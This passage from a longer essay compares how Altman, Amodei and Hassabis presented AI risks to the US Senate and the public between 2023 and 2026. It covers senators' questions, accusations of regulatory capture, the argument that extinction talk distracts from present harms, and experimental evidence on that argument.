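Amodei had a better discussion of the details of testing than Altman had, though. Blumenthal said that Anthropic used leading biosecurity experts as testers, while another company, as he recalled from Amodei, had used graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei did not want to criticise any company, but agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise. He thought it was more important that the rules could change as people learned which tests worked. He compared regulators to people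 a few years after the invention of flying, looking at a large machine and wondering how to tell whether it would crash.

Blumenthal also asked about models that anyone can download, and Amodei took a clearer position than he had in his written testimony. He accepted open release for small and medium-sized models and thought the risks of those already released were fairly limited. He objected to where the trend was heading, because once a model is public, a company cannot cut off a user or change what the model will do. He did not ask for a ban, but thought Congress should challenge supporters of open release to find guardrails that users could not easily remove.

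Hawley was mostly interested in who owned Anthropic. He asked first about the company's structure, then about Google's stake. Amodei thought it was in the "low double digits" and agreed that the figures in the press sounded broadly right. He stressed that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about buying computing power. Hawley asked why nobody had announced the deal when it happened, and whether Google planned to build Anthropic's chatbot into its search engine. Amodei said that wasn't happening then and that he couldn't speak to the future.

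Amodei then described Claude's "constitution", the written principles Anthropic uses to train it, which include an instruction not to produce misinformation. Hawley asked whether they also included an instruction "not to help massive companies make a profit". He said he appreciated Amodei's intentions, but that what counted as ethical would depend on who controlled the technology. Blackburn later said Amodei seemed to have "got a little aggravated" while answering.

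Altman had not faced these questions, although Microsoft had reportedly invested far more in OpenAI than Google had in Anthropic. Marcus told the May hearing that OpenAI was now "largely beholden to Microsoft", which GeekWire put at the top of its report, and Booker mentioned Microsoft's backing when asking about the power of large companies. But in Hendrix's transcript, no senator asks Altman how much of OpenAI Microsoft owned. Hawley did not bring up Microsoft's share, which he put at close to 49%, until July, when he was questioning Amodei.

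Hawley was friendlier to Amodei in the second round. Amodei's first recommendation had been to secure the supply of chips, and Hawley asked what would happen to AI if China invaded Taiwan. They agreed that the United States should move faster to protect its supply. Hawley also wanted a broader separation from China, but Amodei said he did not know enough to judge a ban on Chinese components.

Hawley then read from that day's Wall Street Journal about Kenyan workers who had screened violent and sexual material for ChatGPT. They earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average, while OpenAI said it had believed they were getting more than $12. Altman was not there to answer the criticism. Amodei said that Anthropic's training method reduced the need for such work, and that its contractors' staff were mostly in the United States and Canada and earned more than California's minimum wage. Hawley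 was glad that Amodei was "charting a different course".

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Amodei asked for a testing regime and gave a more exact deadline than before. Because of the biological risks, he would aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and he warned of "a really bad time" if no restraints were in place. Hawley thanked the panel, said this was really helpful, and asked whether AI companies should have to pay people for the use of their personal data.

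### Was there alarm in both parties?

News reports gave the impression that Amodei's warning had alarmed the whole subcommittee. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties were alarmed about the malicious use of AI, mainly for biological attack. A longer version of the story, TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), quoted one Democrat, Blumenthal, on human extinction, and one Republican, Hawley, whose quotation was about making sure that AI is "actually good for the American people" and not about weapons.

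Hendrix's transcript suggests the same. Both parties were worried about AI, but only Blumenthal discussed biological attacks. Klobuchar spoke about elections and telephone scams, Blackburn about privacy and music, and Hawley about national security, by which he meant chips and China.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended the hearing for its substantive discussion of existential risk. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) includes quotations about global security risks. Blumenthal's are about out-of-control machines and engineered viruses. Hawley's are about companies becoming "a total law unto themselves" and the Senate's failure to act.

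Blumenthal closed by praising the hearing's "bipartisan unanimity", by which he meant agreement that the federal government should provide guidance. That agreement was unusual, but it already existed in May, before Amodei spoke to the subcommittee about biology.

### What the comparison can show

Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn spoke at both hearings. If their interest had depended on how the witness described the danger, their questions should have changed between Altman, who talked about harm in general, and Amodei, who talked about biological weapons.

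| Senator | Main subjects in May | Main subjects in July |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Accuracy of models, jobs, privacy, enforcement | Elections, out-of-control AI, biological testing, open models |
| Hawley (Republican) | Elections, personal data, a pause, lawsuits | Google's stake, chips and Taiwan, overseas labour, payment for data |
| Klobuchar (Democrat) | Election misinformation, local news, researchers' access to data | Election fakes, scams, researchers' access to data |
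| Blackburn (Republican) | Musicians' rights, privacy | Musicians' rights, privacy |

Klobuchar and Blackburn raised much the same subjects at both hearings. Hawley changed subjects but remained concerned with the power of large companies and what they do to ordinary Americans. Between the hearings, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies, an idea he had put to Altman in May. Only Blumenthal moved noticeably towards the witness's subject, and he had already favoured a stronger regulator. The subcommittee's response fits Entman's caution that people bring their own ideas to a message.

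The hearings had different panels, which makes the senators' reactions to Altman and Amodei hard to compare. Altman sat beside a critic who wanted stricter rules and a company representative who wanted looser ones, so he looked reasonable and moderate. Amodei sat beside Bengio and Russell, two distinguished academics who shared his fears. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* introduced them as "a trio". Bengio also cited Altman, telling the senators he had warned that things "could go terribly wrong", though Altman's phrase in May had been "quite wrong". Because the other two witnesses made similar arguments, nobody can tell how much of Blumenthal's alarm was due to Amodei.

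Altman also had advantages unrelated to his account of the risks. He ran the company whose product the senators and their staff had been trying out. He testified first, when senators could still imagine getting ahead of AI as they had failed to do with social media. He had also spent an evening with dozens of lawmakers at a dinner for 60, which Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* said "surely didn't seem to hurt". Amodei had talked privately with Blumenthal before July, but nobody reported a similar dinner.

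When Altman next testified in Congress, in May 2025, he warned another Senate committee against rules that might slow American companies down. He had reversed his advice on licensing, but he again faced "largely friendly and deferential lawmakers", according to Fortune (2025). The simplest explanation is that both times he told the committee something most of its members were ready to hear. In 2023 they regretted not regulating social media, and in 2025 they wanted to beat China.

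The biological warning reached Congress again in June 2026, when Altman joined Amodei and Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft AI, in an open letter asking for more safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*).

### Europe, where there was a law to discuss

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met all three men together in London in the week after Altman's hearing. The joint meeting shows that his government took all three companies seriously, but it does not show that the government preferred one man's account of the danger.

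Altman's trip to Europe went less smoothly than his trip to Washington. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier AI systems. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but might have to stop operating in the EU if it could not. He withdrew the remark within days and said the company had no plans to leave. In June, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the Act that would have affected it.

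Altman could have held all these views consistently. He had asked the Senate to license future systems far more powerful than GPT-4, while the disputed parts of the European law would have applied to products OpenAI was already selling. But companies had more to lose from the European rules, because lawmakers were close to adopting them, while the American licensing agency was still only an idea.

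At the May hearing, about a week before Altman's remark in Europe, no senator asked him whether OpenAI could accept the EU's AI Act. His answer would have shown whether he welcomed regulation in general or only the kind he had proposed. Blumenthal noted that Europe was ahead of the United States, and Coons asked Montgomery whether the European approach was the right one. She said it made a lot of sense. Blumenthal came closest to raising the issue in his closing remarks, when he complained of industries that tell Congress they favour rules, "but not those rules". He exempted that day's witnesses, whose willingness he thought was "genuine and authentic".

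### Hassabis was not in the room

Hassabis appeared at neither hearing, but his employer came up often. In May, Marcus accused Alphabet of rushing out products and giving less weight to safety because it was competing with Microsoft. In July, Hawley named Google among the companies he expected to profit from AI whatever happened to the public.

Senators treated DeepMind itself much more gently. When Blumenthal asked who was closest to the United States in developing AI, Russell put Britain, "DeepMind in particular", ahead of China. He added that Google was now merging the company "more forcefully" into the larger organisation. The senators saw DeepMind as an ally's research laboratory in that exchange, but in most others they saw it as part of Google, which they distrusted.

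Hassabis would have had trouble keeping those two descriptions apart under oath. Hawley asked Amodei what Google would do with a chatbot that could hold people's attention, and Amodei twice said he couldn't speak for Google's decisions. Hassabis ran Google's AI research and could not have given that answer. His comparison with climate change might have interested Coons, who had raised the IPCC in May. Judging by how Hawley questioned Amodei, it probably would not have spared Hassabis the questions about Google's profits.

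## How critics, the press and the public received them

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis faced harsher criticism outside Congress than in it. Some critics accused them of frightening people to win rules that would protect their own companies. Others complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing, or asked why anyone who believed such warnings would keep building the technology. In 2023 most of these critics treated the three men as a group and paid little attention to what each had proposed.

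### Fear, rules and profit

The accusation of regulatory capture is that the heads of the leading AI companies stand to gain from frightening people with their warnings. The reasoning is that governments are readier to impose costly rules when people are afraid, and that such rules favour large companies, a danger Altman himself had raised with the senators.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in start-ups, made this case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay that SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement. He borrowed an idea that economists had drawn from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Devout Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, while the bootleggers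 are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source developers.

Andreessen offered banking as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. He claimed that the big banks had co-opted the law, and pointed out that they were now much larger. But banks can grow for many reasons, so their size doesn't show that the law helped them.

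Andreessen's argument works even if the warnings are true, because bootleggers can profit from a real danger as easily as from an imaginary one. He thought this danger was imaginary. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error", since software is not alive and has no goals, and he complained that believers could not name a testable hypothesis. Whether or not this objection answers OpenAI's worries about superintelligence, it does not apply to Amodei's main warning, in which the person using the model supplies the goal.

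Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "doing massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. He made the accusation on X on 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley Park summit. He expected their "fearmongering campaigns", if they worked, to leave a small number of companies in control of AI, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He also expected open-source AI to be "regulated out of existence".

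Andrew Ng made a similar charge in the same week. He had taught Altman at Stanford and co-founded Google Brain, which had just become part of Hassabis's company. He said some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", according to Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023). In the quoted remarks, he accused companies, not individuals. He objected especially to licensing, which he thought could crush innovation. He also wrote in a letter to readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he did not understand how AI could lead to human extinction.

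These accusers had interests too. Andreessen's firm would lose money if regulation held back start-ups, and Meta was giving away its Llama models, so strict rules on open release would have hurt it more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta was rich enough to afford any licence, so its opposition suggests that a company's business model matters as much as its size in deciding whether a rule suits it. Having an interest can't be enough to discredit the warnings without also discrediting the accusations, so it is more useful to look at what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis each asked for.

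### Who would have gained from each proposal

Altman's licence is the kind of barrier the critics had in mind. He tried to answer them in advance by exempting weaker models, so an ordinary start-up would not have needed a licence. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would need its first licence just as it became a serious competitor, while OpenAI would already have a legal department and a record with the agency. A developer who wanted to publish a very capable model for anyone to download would be even worse off, because the agency could not recall the copies after withdrawing the licence.

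Altman's later conduct seems to fit plain self-interest better than the capture theory, in which he was campaigning over a long period for a protected market. By May 2025 OpenAI was richer and could have afforded licensing more easily, yet he had turned against it. A threshold set just above GPT-4 would have exempted OpenAI's products in 2023 and covered their successors two years later. A self-interested company might support rules that apply to it only later and oppose them once they do.

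Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That'll Totally Work* gave an account of the May hearing that fits Altman better. It noted that technology executives had learned to support the type of regulation they preferred instead of openly opposing regulation. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe that spring, against parts of a law that would have covered its current products, fits this pattern.

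Amodei did not ask for licences, but his plan was in one respect harder on small companies than Altman's. He suggested that Congress could require safety tests "for all models", which, read literally, would have included those of a ten-person start-up. He also worried about the trend towards open release of powerful models, which Meta practised and Anthropic did not. The complaints from LeCun and Ng about open source therefore apply more to Amodei than to Altman, who had called for leaving open-source projects below the threshold alone. But Amodei also wanted public money for better tests, which would have made them cheaper for everybody, and he accepted that strict standards might slow his own company down.

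Of the three, Hassabis gave critics the least to object to. A scientific panel that writes reports places no burden on anyone. His Kitemark might have done so if large customers had refused to buy a model without one, since a small developer could struggle to afford 10,000 tests. The inspectorate he hoped to see one day would have raised the same questions as Altman's. LeCun nonetheless accused all three men of lobbying. One defence of LeCun is that a company's lobbying can differ from what its chief executive says in interviews. NBC Chicago reported that Google DeepMind was advising the British government closely before the summit, but LeCun's quoted remarks include no example of what Hassabis had lobbied for.

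Hassabis answered two days later. He "pretty much" disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, denied that his company was seeking regulatory capture, and said governments should not be having this conversation "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". This explains why he spoke when he did, but not who would bear the cost of the rules. Denying bad motives could not settle that question, because a rule can entrench a large company whether or not its chief executive meant it to.

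The argument was least reliable in claiming that fear would lead to rules. Senators in 2023 already wanted to regulate AI, mostly because they regretted leaving social media alone, and hardly any of them discussed extinction. Congress then passed no licensing law. The main federal bill of 2026 would put its duties on the largest developers. LeCun had accused OpenAI and Google's DeepMind of endangering open source, but in July 2026 OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open models, organised by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

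### Does talk of extinction hide present harms?

Other critics wanted more regulation of AI companies and thought talk of extinction was getting in the way. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google dismissed in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models, argued this with colleagues in a March 2023 reply to the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. DAIR (2023), the research institute she leads, published the reply. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," Gebru and her colleagues wrote. They listed harms that the letter had ignored, including the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

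Gebru and other critics wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be legally responsible for what their products do. Ng and Andreessen distrusted the same executives but feared new rules. The kind of law Gebru wanted would cost small companies more in proportion to their size, so the two criticisms can't simply be combined.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, objected in May to the publicity around Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to warn about the technology. She said his alarm was distracting people "from the fact that these are technologies controlled by a handful of corporations", according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. Hinton had said on television that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker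 replied that harms to black people, women, disabled people and insecure workers were existential for those who suffered them.

Gebru and her colleagues were answering a letter that Altman had criticised, and Whittaker was answering a man who had given up his job to speak, so neither statement was about the three executives. Critics applied the objection to the executives after they signed the extinction statement. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Gebru that June described talk of existential risk as a diversion by the same people who were putting large sums into AI companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes an editorial in the journal Nature that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, Myers West and Kak attributed the extinction statement to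 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and insisted that AI's risks were real and not science fiction.

Swoboda and colleagues, mostly philosophers, tried to turn the objection into a proper argument. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harm because it increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

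They found the first of these claims poorly supported. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does, and a richer industry could spend more on present problems as well as future ones. On the second claim, they pointed out that academics, politicians and campaigners had signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter that Gebru attacked.

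### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which kept them from choosing the tests after seeing the results.

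The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

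The existential headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction objection predicts that concern about immediate harms should fall at the same time. These were the changes:

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
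|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Their likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

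A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some will look true by chance. Only one row supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but this result narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold and did not reappear in the larger third study.

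Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so the public was not preoccupied with extinction. Their biggest worries included bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The participants were people who take surveys online, balanced for politics and gender, and they read only a few headlines before answering. Months of such headlines might have a different effect.

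Whether institutions are distracted is a harder question, since a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a government can find time, money and staff for both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

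The events of 2023 give mixed support to the critics' claim that extinction warnings were a distraction. Most of the senators who spoke at both hearings raised much the same concerns after the extinction statement as before it, so the Senate was hardly distracted. The Bletchley Park summit better supports the critics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised its focus on existential risk at the time.

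The objection also applies to the three men to different degrees, which their critics rarely mentioned. It applies most to Amodei, who advised senators to concentrate on dangers two or three years away on the grounds that Congress already had proposals for the short-term ones. OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority that would deal only with existential risk, though Altman also asked for rules on current products. In his reply to LeCun, Hassabis began his list of risks that "we need to deal with" with misinformation, deepfakes and bias, followed by misuse by bad actors and the control of future systems.

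### Warning about it and building it

In March 2023, days after releasing GPT-4, Altman said OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of the technology, according to VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of 'Stochastic Parrots' remain, say researchers*. His remark raised the question of why he had released it. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who went from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

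Andreessen also suggested that saying your work might end the world is a way to claim it is important without seeming to boast. He quoted a remark attributed to John von Neumann about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He advised readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

The charge of hypocrisy can mean that the executives do not believe their own warnings, or that they believe them and are acting wrongly. Critics who make the first accusation have to account for the companies' stated reasons for building AI, which were its benefits and the fear that less careful people would build it first. These may be bad reasons, but people can sincerely hold them. The second accusation is more serious, and making it means accepting that the danger is real. Neither accusation shows that the warnings are false, just as a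 tobacco executive who says that cigarettes kill is right even if he keeps selling them.

Andreessen's advice to watch actions is fair, but the evidence from them is mixed. Anthropic's delay in releasing the first Claude counts in its favour, and Hassabis's call for "greater speed" counts against him. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it might have been, because its shares rose on the news.

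Amodei invites the charge of hypocrisy more than Altman or Hassabis because he put a number on the risk and they published none. TechRadar compared his 25% to a car with a one-in-four chance of exploding whenever the driver turns the key. It suggested that most people would start walking, while Amodei would become a mechanic and check the car before getting in. The comparison favors him because it leaves out the other people exposed to the risk. TechRadar still thought his way of putting the risk was useful because it left people something to do about it.

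### In the press

Altman's Senate appearance is the clearest case of reporters and commentators drawing opposite conclusions from the same words, which were vague enough for people to hear what they expected. Gizmodo described a "charm offensive" and "rosy testimony" meant to win light regulation. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, the director of research at Gebru's institute, and the linguist Emily Bender took nearly the reverse view, treating his remark that the technology could go "quite wrong" as an allusion to extinction risk. Hawley, who was in the room, had left extinction off his list of AI's dangers.

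Amodei was easier to report on because he named a specific danger and a date, but the press didn't always treat him separately. In *Beware of Fear-Mongering in AI Regulation; Meta Scores Another Point for Open-Source*, Palazzolo grouped him with Altman as an executive who was "fanning the flames" and might have another agenda. Her examples were bills before Congress about AI and nuclear launches and about AI and biosecurity, a subject on which Amodei had been much more specific.

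Hassabis mostly reached the public through interviews, in which he could explain himself at length, and he came across as a scientist with a policy idea. Swoboda and colleagues open their paper by naming him and Hinton as Nobel laureates who had called for safeguards, though both won their prizes in 2024. The opening doesn't mention Altman. Unlike most critics, LeCun, who called all three men lobbyists, gave Hassabis no credit for being a researcher.

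### Separate reputations

Critics have since faulted each of the three men for different things. With Altman, the question became whether people could trust what he said. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and he returned within days. The board's allegation concerned his dealings with colleagues, not his views on catastrophe, but it still damaged his credibility on the subject, because outsiders have to take much of what AI companies say about their own safety on trust. Hanna and Bender, writing soon afterwards, introduced him as the "embattled" head of OpenAI.

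Amodei made much the same complaint in July 2025, without naming Altman. He told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that he had left to found Anthropic partly because safety work fails when a company's leaders are not sincere, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. By then he was Altman's competitor and had reason to want customers and recruits to compare the two men's sincerity.

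By 2025, critics were accusing Amodei of fearmongering and of wanting to control the industry. Lichtenberg attributed the charge to figures like Huang. Amodei described it as the claim that he "thinks he's the only one who can build this safely", and called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". LeCun had said something similar about the leading companies in general in 2023, when he blamed their calls for regulation on a "superiority complex", as The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, also accused Amodei's company in 2025 of using fear to obtain favourable regulation.

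Nvidia told Fortune that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. The dispute was partly about sales, since Nvidia sells chips to thousands of start-ups and open-source developers, and Anthropic was supporting limits on chip exports. Anthropic said Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI. That seems to be right, because in his 2023 testimony he claimed only that a careful company at the frontier does some good there. A critic could fairly reply that he must think Anthropic more careful than its rivals, or he would have had little reason to found it.

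Amodei was also unhappy with people who thought AI too dangerous to build. He said he got "very angry" when anyone called him a doomer, and he dismissed the argument that nobody could make the technology safe as "nonsense". By then, some critics faulted him for wanting to slow the industry down, and others for being part of it.

Hassabis was received more favourably. On 14 July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal supervision, which would start with voluntary reviews of models before release and might later make them compulsory. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised it publicly, and Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The proposal presumably appealed partly because it would require little of anyone at first.

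Hassabis's plan revived the suspicion of regulatory capture. Axios compared it to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and is funded by them. A body that depends on AI companies for its income would have reason to keep them content. The agency Amodei had proposed in June would be harder for the industry to control and could block models from its first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum that would reward compliant countries and companies with access to frontier models, so the forum would need the cooperation of the companies that made them. Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find any of these systems harder to deal with than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. The capture argument had been weakest against Hassabis in 2023, but by 2026 his plan gave the industry the most say of the three in its own supervision.
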